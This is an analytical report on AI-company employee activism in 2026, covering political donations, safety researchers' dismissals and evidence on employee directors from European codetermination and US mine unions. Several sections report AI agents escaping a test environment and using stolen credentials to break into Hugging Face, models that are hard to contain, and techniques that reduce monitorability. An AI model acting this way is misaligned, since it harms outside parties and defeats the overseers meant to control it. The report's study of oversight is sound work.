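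The endorsements are in some ways more informative than the resignation, because Coxon had already given up the job, while the colleagues still had managers and, most likely, unvested shares in a company about to go public. They probably risked less than ordinary employees would have, because, as Curi describes, companies compete for elite researchers by offering favourable vesting schedules and letting them say more or less what they like on social media. The endorsements also came from only "several" people in a workforce of more than 5,000.

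A public dispute like this is useful to a board, even if it embarrasses the company. The two directors on Anthropic's safety and risk committee came from outside the AI industry and may not have known which researchers to question, but after September they had a list of names.

### Greg Brockman's political donations

OpenAI's employees had a more specific complaint about their president, Greg Brockman. In 2025 Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. It runs a super PAC, a US political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

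Employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Leading the Future denies opposing all regulation and says it supports federal rules but not policies that would stifle innovation. Its spending shows why researchers who favoured stricter laws were angry. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the group spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state law imposing safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Bores narrowly lost a primary election for Congress, although groups on the other side spent more than $19 million.

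The dispute developed over several months:

- **February 2026.** Leading the Future told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. It did not.
- **May.** Employees questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the group at a meeting. Brockman told an interviewer that he did not agree with all of its spending.
- **1 June.** Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post, according to internal messages that Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, obtained. This was presumably the post in which OpenAI declared that no outside political group spoke for it.
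- **June, ten days after the post appeared.** Brockman told staff on Slack, the company's messaging system, that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". He had "no plans to donate more at this time".
- **July.** News came out that OpenAI employees were funding a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance.
- **30 September.** The New York Times reported that the Brockmans had dropped the second gift.

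Stan (2026) reports that Greg Brockman backed out of a second $25m donation and never announced the decision publicly. Guardrails Alliance, a group raising money against Brockman, attributed the decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an obvious interest in claiming a victory.

Brockman's message is better evidence because he wrote it to employees before the press knew of his decision, and he mentioned the effect on them in the sentence before he said he would stop donating. He did not say that this effect was his reason for stopping, and the phrase "at this time" left him free to donate later.

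However, the payment was already late by April, before the meeting with Lehane. Employees may have been objecting for some time, or something else may have held it up. Brockman had his own doubts about the group's spending. He was also a defendant in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial that spring and would have made another large political gift awkward. Staff pressure may have turned the delay into a decision not to pay.

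The employees' own donations were much smaller. Seven current employees gave Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, but one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, provided $200,000 of it. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe each gave $5,000. Because the total mostly reflects one person's convictions, it is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed.

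The seven had given less than 1 per cent as much as the Brockmans, who gave $25 million. If employees did persuade Brockman to withhold the second $25 million, they changed the balance of money far more by arguing with him than they could have by donating. Leading the Future's super PAC had still raised nearly $76 million by the end of June, compared with about $742,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

OpenAI said that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity. That distinction is legally important, but a serving president can't easily keep personal politics separate from the company's, especially on how the government should regulate the company. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that promotes oversight of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the damage an executive's donations could do in such cases. The reported exchanges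 at OpenAI were all between employees and executives, so staff seem to have been doing a job that Freed would give to directors.

### Who changed OpenAI's position on state laws?

OpenAI came to support the Illinois and California bills in the same period. Employees claimed some of the credit, but OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology", in particular how quickly it was advancing.

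These explanations conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's executives learn what the technology can do largely from the researchers who build and test it. If a researcher shows an executive an alarming test result and uses it to argue that the company should accept outside audits, both the technology and the researcher have influenced the decision. The spokesperson's account rules out only that OpenAI changed its position to keep its staff happy.

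It is hard to tell what changed the executives' minds, because OpenAI did not publish its reasons at the time and there is no comparison case in which they changed their minds about a bill that researchers did not care about. The Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's own agents attacked another company, could have convinced them without the petitions, and so could the growing political opposition to AI.

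Some officials believed staff pressure had been decisive and resented it. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies opposed proposals at one point and supported them at another. A source close to the Trump administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had recently signed with the president.

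The complaint is useful evidence because the source had no reason to flatter the researchers. The source may still have exaggerated their role, since someone who wanted lighter regulation would rather blame a few activists than accept that OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds.

Inconsistency does harm when a legislator weakens a bill to meet a company's objections, then finds that the company would have accepted the original, because the legislator has given up protections for nothing. But consistency is worth little if the position is wrong. People who thought OpenAI had been resisting sensible rules should want it to change its position, even if that made negotiations messier.

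### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October, the day after the news about Brockman's donation, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The background was an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published its findings on 26 August.

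The dismissed researchers' accounts concern three different sets of events:

- Korbak was METR's technical point of contact during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
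- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it. It failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.
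- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

All three deny giving The Information the material for its 1 September article, which suggested that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model made the model harder to monitor. They point out that the leak damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

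OpenAI, by contrast, said in a post on 9 October that it had dismissed the researchers after "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In the same statement, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also covers, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it did not publish the details.

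Later in October, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had switched on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. People often use disappearing messages for security as well as to hide things. Ilya Sutskever used a disappearing email for his memo about Altman in 2023. The missing messages therefore prove little, but they make it harder for the researchers to show that they did nothing wrong.

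Much of the disagreement is about whether OpenAI's policies were clear. The company says they were, while the researchers say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and colleagues were writing policies for it as they went along. Both could be partly right if a general confidentiality policy was clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an outside investigator. Someone who removes the details they consider sensitive can also sincerely believe they have shared nothing confidential, even if their employer disagrees.

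OpenAI has an interest in controlling what information leaves the company, because details of how it trains models could help rivals, including those that care less about monitoring their models. It cannot let each employee decide alone which secrets to share in the name of safety. Balesni's task made a conflict between secrecy and safety nearly unavoidable, because he was negotiating technical limits with companies that OpenAI normally keeps its techniques secret from.

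OpenAI chose to publish so little about the dismissals that its remaining staff have to guess the reasons for them. The company could have described the type of rule each person broke without revealing any secrets. An employee who now wants to call METR about a worrying result does not know whether Korbak lost his job for talking too freely, for using the wrong app or for something else, so the safest course is not to call. California's whistleblower law would not protect the call.

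The dismissals have this effect whether or not they were fair. In the earlier example of a critical letter, if the events of October raised the researcher's chance of dismissal from 2 to 10 per cent, the expected cost of signing would rise from $100,000 to $500,000. In July, Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, took the donations to Guardrails Alliance as a sign that OpenAI's employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders", but fewer of them may have felt that way by November.

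On 31 August, OpenAI answered questions from Congress about the Hugging Face incident and cited assessments by METR and Redwood Research, according to a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar. About a month later, it dismissed the employee who was METR's main technical contact, reportedly after finding messages to a Redwood researcher. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but an outside investigation is more useful if the employees who deal with the investigators are confident about what they may tell them.

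### What their letter asked for

The three published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to the Safety and Security Committee and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said were also responsible for safety oversight. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an employee seat on the board. They made three main requests.

1. OpenAI should keep its promise of embedded auditors, and should not end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access.
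2. OpenAI should preserve the monitorability of its models, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. While safety depends on this, the company should not go ahead with changes that reduce it.
3. OpenAI should publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and write down how they may work with outside safety organisations.

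The request for written rules is the easiest to grant. Managers could draft them in weeks, and OpenAI would benefit too, since it could point to them when accusing someone of a violation. Preserving monitorability would be much harder. If a less readable design makes a model more capable, a company that rejects it may fall behind one that adopts it. This is why Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies at once. To support their case, the researchers quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

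The Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt releases, so it could help with the first two requests. But monitorability depends on engineers' early decisions about how to design and train a model. If the committee first reviews a model shortly before release, the company may already have spent a great deal of money on a design it cannot monitor. The committee would have to intervene earlier, and to do that it would need someone to tell it what the engineers are planning.

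The committee was also well placed to examine the dismissals. It could have compared the researchers' conduct with OpenAI's written policies, asked METR what Korbak had shared, and checked whether other employees had gone unpunished for the same conduct. Someone without a stake in the dispute would then have known whether the company was punishing misconduct or removing critics. None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly to the letter. OpenAI defended the dismissals in its post of 9 October, but its own conduct was in question.

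### Twenty Democrats and a pause

Members of Congress had been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about security failures since August. In a statement on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that neither company had been open enough. Casar, a Texas Democrat, told OpenAI that its response was "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he requested. He was also concerned about the limited scope of the investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

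On 29 October, Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They wanted him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

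Companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It can hardly discuss personnel files in public, but it could answer some of the questions, such as whether there had been other cases, without naming anyone.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to Casar.

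If the account is right, the employees noticed a problem and took it to management before any harm occurred, as companies ask them to. The executives who heard the warning were also responsible for the schedule it threatened, so they had a reason to reject it. Under California's law, a report through the company's anonymous channel would have had to reach the directors within about three months, possibly before the break-in. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. In late October it said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

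According to the Democrats' letter, OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. None of the year's staff campaigns had won nearly as much restraint from the company. The pause was still in force at the end of October, and the lawmakers wanted it to continue until independent oversight was in place. They evidently considered OpenAI's existing committees insufficient.

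It is unclear how much staff influenced the pause. The employees' warning looked much more credible after the Hugging Face incident, and later security incidents gave OpenAI further reasons to stop. A company can end a voluntary pause when it likes, so who makes that decision matters as much as the pause itself. If executives alone can end it, they will face the same pressure to ship on time that led them to dismiss the original warning.

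### Doubts about the strongest models

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

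Axios did not describe a campaign with signatures and demands, and its "many" could mean anything from dozens of people to most of the research staff. Financial self-interest is unlikely to explain the report, because Anthropic had closed its public offering four days earlier and its employees had strong financial reasons to want investors to stay confident. A year of security incidents may have made staff at Anthropic and OpenAI more willing to risk some of their shares' value, or the employees with doubts may simply have been the ones who talked to reporters.

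OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Staff were debating that last point because one proposal was to use future frontier models only internally.

Anthropic's point matters for any safety committee whose main power is to stop a release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before there was any question of releasing what the test produced. A company could satisfy such a committee by keeping a dangerous model from customers, and still use the model to write code, run experiments and build its successor. Employees would then be almost the only people who could see what the model did. To prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, a committee would need authority over testing and internal use, and a way to hear from those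 employees.

### Policy, boards and public knowledge

Staff campaigns in 2026 got their clearest results on matters that an executive could decide alone. Brockman could stop donating without asking anyone, and OpenAI could publish a blog post or endorse a bill without changing its governing documents. None of the campaigns is known to have changed who sits on either company's board or what management must tell directors.

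| Campaign | Effect on company policy | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon letters | Complicated a deal at Anthropic; did not keep OpenAI or Google out of military work | Employees of rival companies supported Anthropic's limits |
| Pacing the Frontier | None known | More than 1,000 AI workers, including executives, wanted tools for slowing down |
| Coxon's resignation | None known | Several current Anthropic employees shared his concerns |
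| Brockman's donations | Probably helped to stop the second gift and to distance OpenAI from the group | Researchers were funding their president's opponents |
| The three researchers' letter | None known | Staff and managers disagreed about contact with outside investigators |
| Concerns in November | Both companies said they might slow down | Internal models were hard to contain |

The campaigns led to no board changes, partly because staff wanted other things. None of these campaigns at OpenAI or Anthropic is reported to have demanded an employee seat on the board, although a researcher at Google DeepMind raised the idea that year. Employees who disliked a contract, a donation or a dismissal asked for a decision about it, which they could hope to get within weeks. A board seat would have taken longer to win and would not have settled the immediate dispute. Anthropic rewrote its rules for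 electing directors that autumn, but it did so for its public offering.

The campaigns' largest effect was probably on public knowledge, which helps officials oversee the companies. Casar could ask OpenAI about the ignored warnings only because somebody had told The New York Times about them. State attorneys general, who can enforce OpenAI's promises, depend on similar information. But much of it came out through leaked messages and anonymous interviews, and companies respond to leaks by restricting what their employees can see and whom they can talk to. The researchers who lost their jobs in October had been working on two official alternatives to leaking, an outside investigation and an agreement between companies. If their colleagues conclude that official contact with outsiders is as risky as leaking, some will say nothing, and others will go to a reporter, who can keep their names secret.

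## Studies of employee directors and unions in other industries

No frontier developer reserves a board seat for an employee, so evidence about what such a director would do has to come from other industries, and most of it is European. Employees have a legal right to elect some directors in Norway and in 18 of the 28 countries that were in the European Union before Britain left (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, *A Seat at the Table*, 2025). Evidence on safety is scarcer, and the best of it concerns unions in American coal mines.

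### How codetermination works

A large German company has an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints, sets the pay of and dismisses the executives. The supervisory board often has to approve the largest investments too. Under codetermination, employees elect some of the supervisory board's members by secret ballot, mostly choosing colleagues who are not managers. These employee directors have the same powers as the directors whom shareholders elect, and they owe their duties to the company, not to the people who voted for them. Most also sit on the works council, a separate elected body with a say over matters such as working hours and dismissals.

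The number of seats for employee directors depends on the country and the size of the company. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) give the German rules in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, and Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024) give the Finnish ones in *Voice at Work*. Mina and colleagues give the French rules.

| Country | Companies covered | Employee seats |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | About 500 to 2,000 employees | A third of the supervisory board |
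| Germany | More than 2,000 employees | Half, but shareholders have the tie-breaking vote |
| Finland | 150 or more employees, if they ask | Whatever the two sides agree; failing that, a fifth of a board or management group |
| France (2015 law) | 1,000 or more employees in France, or 5,000 worldwide | One, or two on a board of 12 or more |

Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees and seven directors. If the French rule applied to it, staff would choose one of the seven. Even in the largest German companies, shareholders' directors who vote together can outvote the employees' directors.

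Germany's codetermination laws, which give employees seats on company boards, exempt organisations that mainly pursue charitable or scientific aims, among others. OpenAI's nonprofit might have qualified for the exemption, so the board that dismissed Sam Altman might not have had an employee director even under laws as strong as Germany's.

Requiring all large American companies to have employee directors would probably take an act of Congress, because a state requirement would conflict with federal labour law, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2019). Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed such an act in 2018, which would have let employees elect 40 per cent of the directors at companies with revenue above $1 billion.

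### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing companies that have employee directors with companies that don't can be misleading, as Norway shows. Employees there have a right to board representation in firms with at least 30 staff, but somebody has to ask for it, so the firms that have it may differ from the rest in other ways. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) followed people who changed jobs to compare the same person's pay in different firms. Workers earned more at firms with employee directors, and their pay depended less on how well the firm was doing.

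Firms with employee directors paid better, but they were also much larger and more unionised, and large, unionised firms pay better whoever sits on the board. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Blandhol and colleagues report that the pay gains disappear once they account for firm size and union membership. The higher pay was probably due to those two factors rather than to the directors.

Scarpino, in *Economic Democracy at Work*, finds that German companies with employee directors paid workers a larger share of the value the companies produced in 2023 and 2024. But German law assigns seats mainly by company size, so companies with more employee directors are mostly bigger, and size may explain the difference.

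### Germany's accidental experiment

A perfect test of employee directors' effects would choose by lottery which companies had to have them. No country has done that, but a 1994 German reform came close, and *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) uses it to study those effects.

1. **Find a rule that treats similar companies differently.** German stock corporations, even small ones, used to have to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The reform ended this for small corporations that incorporated on or after 10 August 1994. Older ones had to keep their employee directors, and still do.
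2. **Compare companies from either side of the date.** The main sample has 229 stock corporations that incorporated within two years of it. A company from July 1994 should be much like one from September 1994, apart from its board.
3. **Check that companies did not choose their side.** Politicians agreed to spare the older companies only in late May 1994, which left founders little time to react. The number of new corporations did not jump after the deadline, and the mix of industries stayed about the same.
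4. **Check that the rule changed real boards.** Among listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29 per cent of the seats at the older companies and about 3 per cent at the younger ones.
5. **Compare what happened next.** Social security records show what each company paid its workers, up to 2014.
6. **Remove the effect of age.** Older companies might pay more just because they are older. Jäger and colleagues therefore made the same comparison among 12,639 limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

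To illustrate the last step with invented figures, suppose older stock corporations pay 3 per cent more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies pay 2 per cent more than younger ones. Age would then seem to explain 2 points of the gap between the stock corporations, and employee directors the remaining 1 point.

Employee directors raised pay only slightly, if at all. The best estimates are that companies with employee directors paid comparable workers 0.4 to 2.3 per cent more, and the simpler comparisons rule out a difference much above 4 per cent. Jäger and colleagues also found no clear change in profits.

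More surprisingly, the companies with employee directors had more buildings, machines and other fixed assets per worker. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted that workers with control rights would turn the company's assets into income for themselves, "eating it up", and that investors would foresee this and put in less money. In the best estimates, the difference in fixed assets is above 50 per cent. These estimates are so imprecise that the true figure could be close to zero, but a large fall in investment looks unlikely.

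Jäger and colleagues think employee directors have only small effects on pay partly because they are in a minority and the supervisory board does not set wages directly. The directors may also want similar things to long-term investors. Berthold Huber, who represented workers on Siemens's supervisory board, said the aim was to protect the company over the long term through investment and innovation.

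The companies in this study were very different from OpenAI. Fewer than 7 per cent of the younger stock corporations ever reached 500 employees, and most were not listed, so there were no share prices to compare. Jäger and colleagues also left out scientific research firms because of the legal exemption.

### Finland and France

Finland's 1991 law gave employees representation in company management but very little power. Companies could negotiate the form of representation, and in a 1992 survey about 70 per cent of those with employee representatives had put them on the management team, where almost none could vote. Even representatives on the board had no part in choosing managers, setting their pay or dismissing them. They could not have voted to dismiss a chief executive, as Ilya Sutskever did at OpenAI.

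Harju and colleagues compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149, before and after the law took effect. Productivity rose about 7 per cent more at the larger companies, which the law covered. Some of those companies later shrank below 150 employees, and adjusting for this roughly doubles the estimate. The chance that a worker would leave for unemployment or other non-work fell by about 2 percentage points a year. The law had no clear effect on how many people moved to other jobs, although Hirschman's theory of exit and voice would predict fewer departures.

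Finland went through a severe recession in the early 1990s, with unemployment rising from 3.5 to about 16.5 per cent. Employee representatives might save fewer jobs in a boom, when fewer jobs are in danger.

In a 2020 survey of 111 of the representatives, fewer than 5 per cent thought they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One said in an interview that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". If representatives with so little power raised productivity, they probably did so by helping managers and workers exchange information.

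French employee directors have full voting rights, and French unions and employers are much more hostile to each other than their German or Finnish counterparts. Mina and colleagues compared companies just below and just above 1,000 employees, before and after the 2015 law. They needed the comparison over time because a separate law on dismissals already applied at the same size. In most of their estimates, the share of workers on fixed-term contracts fell by 1 to 2 percentage points, from about 5 per cent. They found no harm to profits or productivity. Cooperative labour relations therefore cannot be the only reason employee directors did little damage in Germany and Finland.

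### Why some studies find lower share prices

Shareholders have not always done so well. In *Class Struggle Inside the Firm*, Gorton and Schmid (2002) compared German companies where employees held half the supervisory board with companies where they held a third. The stock market valued the companies with equal representation 26 per cent lower. Gorton and Schmid conclude that employees used their seats to direct more of the company's surplus to themselves, and may also have wanted the company to pursue different goals.

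In *Does good corporate governance include employee representation?*, Fauver and Fuerst (2006) reached a more favourable conclusion. They argue that employee directors bring first-hand knowledge of how the company operates. On their evidence, these directors also monitor managers well, which reduces the losses shareholders suffer when managers serve themselves.

The number of employee seats could explain much of the disagreement. One employee director can tell the board things that no other director knows, while a tenth adds a vote but little new information. In *Corporate Governance and Employee Power in the Boardroom*, Balsmeier, Bermig and colleagues (2011) found such a pattern among the largest listed German companies, where market value rose with employees' voting power up to a point and then fell. Addison and Schnabel (2009) reviewed the German research in *Worker Directors* and judged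 that the best level of employee representation is probably below half.

Gorton and Schmid compared companies where employees hold half the board seats with companies where they hold a third, so the discount they found cannot show whether having some employee directors is worse for a company than having none. The requirement for half the seats also starts at 2,000 employees, so companies with equal representation are larger on average, and size can affect market value in other ways. Jäger and colleagues avoided this problem by using the date of incorporation, but they could not draw conclusions about share prices.

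A lower share price is also ambiguous evidence about safety. If employee directors persuaded an AI company to spend an extra billion dollars on testing, its shares might fall because of spending that safety advocates wanted. None of these studies can separate money that went to workers from money that protected other people.

### Fewer deaths in union mines

Some of the strongest evidence that organised workers can make a dangerous business safer comes from unions, not employee directors. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. The range for deaths is wider, presumably because deaths are rare and a few accidents can change the figures a lot.

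Union mines nevertheless reported more injuries overall. Morantz thinks this is probably because non-union mines left many minor injuries out of their reports. A death or a crushed hand is much harder to hide than a strained back, so serious injuries are the better measure.

The study was observational, and miners may be more likely to unionise at some kinds of mine than at others. Morantz controlled for the mine's size, state, productivity and method of extraction, among other factors, according to Stanford Law School. The safety benefit was largest in bigger mines. Earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s had found no safety benefit from unions, so unions do not automatically make mines safer.

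A union can affect safety in ways that a director can't. It can support a miner on the same day the miner refuses to enter an unsafe tunnel, while a director may not hear about the tunnel until the next board meeting. The Finnish results are consistent with this difference. Harju and colleagues looked at long absences for sickness or injury and could rule out even small improvements after employees gained representation. But nearly all Finnish workplaces of that size also had a separate health and safety representative, so higher-level representation may have added little.

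### Pollution, caution and aircraft

Mine accidents mostly hurt miners, but pollution also harms people outside the company, so studies of pollution are a better guide to what employee directors might do about AI. Scholz and Vitols, in *Board-level codetermination*, scored German companies on the strength of their codetermination. Companies with higher scores were more likely to have targets for reducing pollution, but no more likely to have joined schemes that Scholz and Vitols consider symbolic, such as the UN Global Compact.

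This is encouraging, but a company can set a target without reducing its pollution, and companies with strong codetermination may differ in other ways that lead them to set targets. Pollution also affects many employees directly, because they live near the plant and breathe the same air as their neighbours.

Employee directors might also make companies more cautious about money. The Finnish representatives ranked avoiding layoffs among their most important goals, and someone whose income depends on one employer has good reason to fear its collapse. But that caution may not protect the public. If AI staff believed that a six-month delay would let a rival overtake their company and lead to them losing their jobs, a director who shared their fear might vote for an early release.

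There seems to be no comparable study of whether employee directors make products safer for customers. Boeing could have provided a case. In early 2024, soon after a panel blew off a nearly new 737 Max in flight, the union representing 32,000 of its factory workers in Washington state began negotiating a new contract. It asked for a seat on Boeing's board and a say in safety and quality standards. Axios' *Boeing union wants a board seat and a say on plane safety* (2024) reports that Jon Holden, the local union's president, said this was probably the first time the union had proposed such terms.

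Boeing told Reuters (2024) that it was reviewing all of the union's proposals. When its chief executive announced that he would leave, the engineers' union joined the machinists in calling for a bigger role in decisions (The Stand, *Boeing unions want a seat at the table*, 2024). In June Holden still thought the union deserved a seat on the 13-member board, and by then he also wanted a 40 per cent pay rise over three years and a promise to build Boeing's next all-new aircraft in the region (Fortune, 2024).

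Union members at Boeing overwhelmingly rejected a tentative contract in September and went on strike, even though the company's new chief executive had warned that nobody would win. The strike ended in November with a larger pay rise but no board seat.

The union had more leverage than most groups of employees because Boeing was in crisis over the quality of its aircraft, and the people who built them could stop production. It still did not win the board seat, just as Google's staff had not after their 2018 walkout. A seat is hard to win in contract talks because it competes with pay, pensions and job security. Those benefit every member directly, while one director among 14 would give members only a small chance of influencing a decision. Union leaders who kept members on strike for a board seat alone would probably soon have lost their support.

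### Risks to workers and risks to outsiders

A miner who demands better roof supports is protecting their own life. The company pays for the supports and the miner gets most of the benefit, so a union that follows its members' interests will push for safety whether or not they care about strangers.

Much of the risk from AI falls on people who don't work for the company. If a model harmed the world's 8 billion people equally, Anthropic's 5,000 or so employees would bear less than a millionth of the harm. They would bear a much larger part of the cost of a delay to prevent it, because they own shares. A union or employee director who represented their material interests would therefore have far less reason to insist on safety than a miners' union has.

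This difference is smaller for the most extreme risks. An employee who believes that a model might kill everyone has reason to fear for their own life, as a miner under a weak roof does. But the miner can avoid the danger by refusing to enter the tunnel, while an AI employee who stops work is still at risk if another company builds a similar model. Self-interest may therefore lead the miner to stop and the AI employee to continue, in the hope that their own company will be more careful.

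Other AI risks barely affect the staff. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company. Many Google employees protested against military systems that were unlikely to target them. AI staff can therefore care about outsiders, but that concern is less dependable than a miner's wish to stay alive.

Boeing machinists' personal stake in safety lies somewhere between that of miners and that of AI employees. Faulty aircraft mostly endanger passengers, but Boeing loses orders after crashes, and its machinists can lose their jobs as a result. AI employees also have something to lose from a visible disaster, but less from harm that is slow, hard to trace to one model, or likely to appear only after they have sold their shares.

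### What carries over to AI companies

Employee directors in the minority rarely change a decision that the majority cares about, and this is the finding most likely to hold at an AI company. On a board of seven with one employee director, that director's vote is decisive only when the other six split evenly. Jäger and Schoefer give limited authority as one reason codetermination has had modest effects in Europe. A single researcher on the board would probably not stop a dangerous release without persuading some of the other directors.

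Persuasion depends on information, and the Finnish results are fairly encouraging on that point. However, Finnish managers had good reason to welcome information that raised productivity, while an AI executive trying to meet a release date may not welcome news of a failed safety test. The study shows that people without votes can be useful to a company, but it doesn't show that managers will listen to bad news.

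Jäger and Schoefer suspect that many European workplaces gained little from formal representation because their workers already had plenty of informal influence. The same could be true of AI researchers, who can post criticism online and argue with executives on Slack. But informal influence lasts only while managers tolerate it, and OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 showed some of its limits. Formal representation might add more at a company where staff have become nervous about speaking up.

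The results on investment probably apply in part to AI companies. Jensen and Meckling feared that workers would use their seats to raise their own pay, but a board seat would add little to the bargaining power that AI researchers already have over pay. Investors in an AI company might instead worry that an employee director would support a long and expensive delay. No European study has measured how investors respond to that. Frontier developers also need far more outside capital than the small German companies did, so a modest loss of investor confidence could do more damage.

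Share ownership makes it harder to predict how AI employees would use a board seat. Among large French companies, those with directors elected by employee shareholders had higher profits and market value. Companies where employees elected directors by right showed no such difference, but they paid out less to shareholders. An AI company's staff are both employees and shareholders, so their director could behave like either kind. Who may vote for that director, and whether votes depend on the number of shares held, could therefore matter as much as the seat itself.

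The legal basis of codetermination is the part that applies least to AI companies. A German or French company cannot abolish its employee seats after an argument, and its large domestic competitors must have them too. An AI company that voluntarily created a seat during a crisis could remove it once the staff had calmed down, and its competitors would not have to create one. German employee directors can also get training from unions and usually have the support of a works council. A lone researcher on an American board would have neither, and might have managers who could affect their career.

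The effects of a voluntary seat would also be hard to measure. The companies most likely to create one would be those with angry staff or a recent accident, so comparing them with other AI companies would repeat the mistake that Blandhol and colleagues identified in Norway.

Morantz's result on reporting applies to AI with little change. An AI company whose staff feel safe reporting problems will probably record more failed tests, near misses and complaints than one whose staff keep quiet. A board or regulator that treats a low count as a good sign would then reward the wrong company. Boards and regulators would do better to give more weight to failures that are hard to hide, such as a break-in at somebody else's servers.

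## Ways to give staff a formal role in oversight

European law specifies how many directors employees may elect and who can vote for them. An AI company that wanted to give its staff a formal role would have to settle those questions itself. It could choose from at least six designs, or combine several.

| Design | Who chooses | What information it carries | What it can block | How it could be captured |
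|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected employee director | All staff, by ballot | Everyday knowledge of the company | One vote on any decision | Managers promote a loyal candidate, or voters pick whoever will protect the share price |
| Director nominated by safety staff | The safety teams | Test results and doubts about them | One vote on any decision | Managers change who counts as safety staff |
| Non-voting observer | Staff or the board | As much as directors let the observer hear and say | Nothing | Directors hold the real discussion elsewhere |
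| Direct line to a board committee | Usually the chief executive, who hires the head of safety | Unedited safety reports | Nothing, unless the committee acts | The chief executive controls the person's pay and job |
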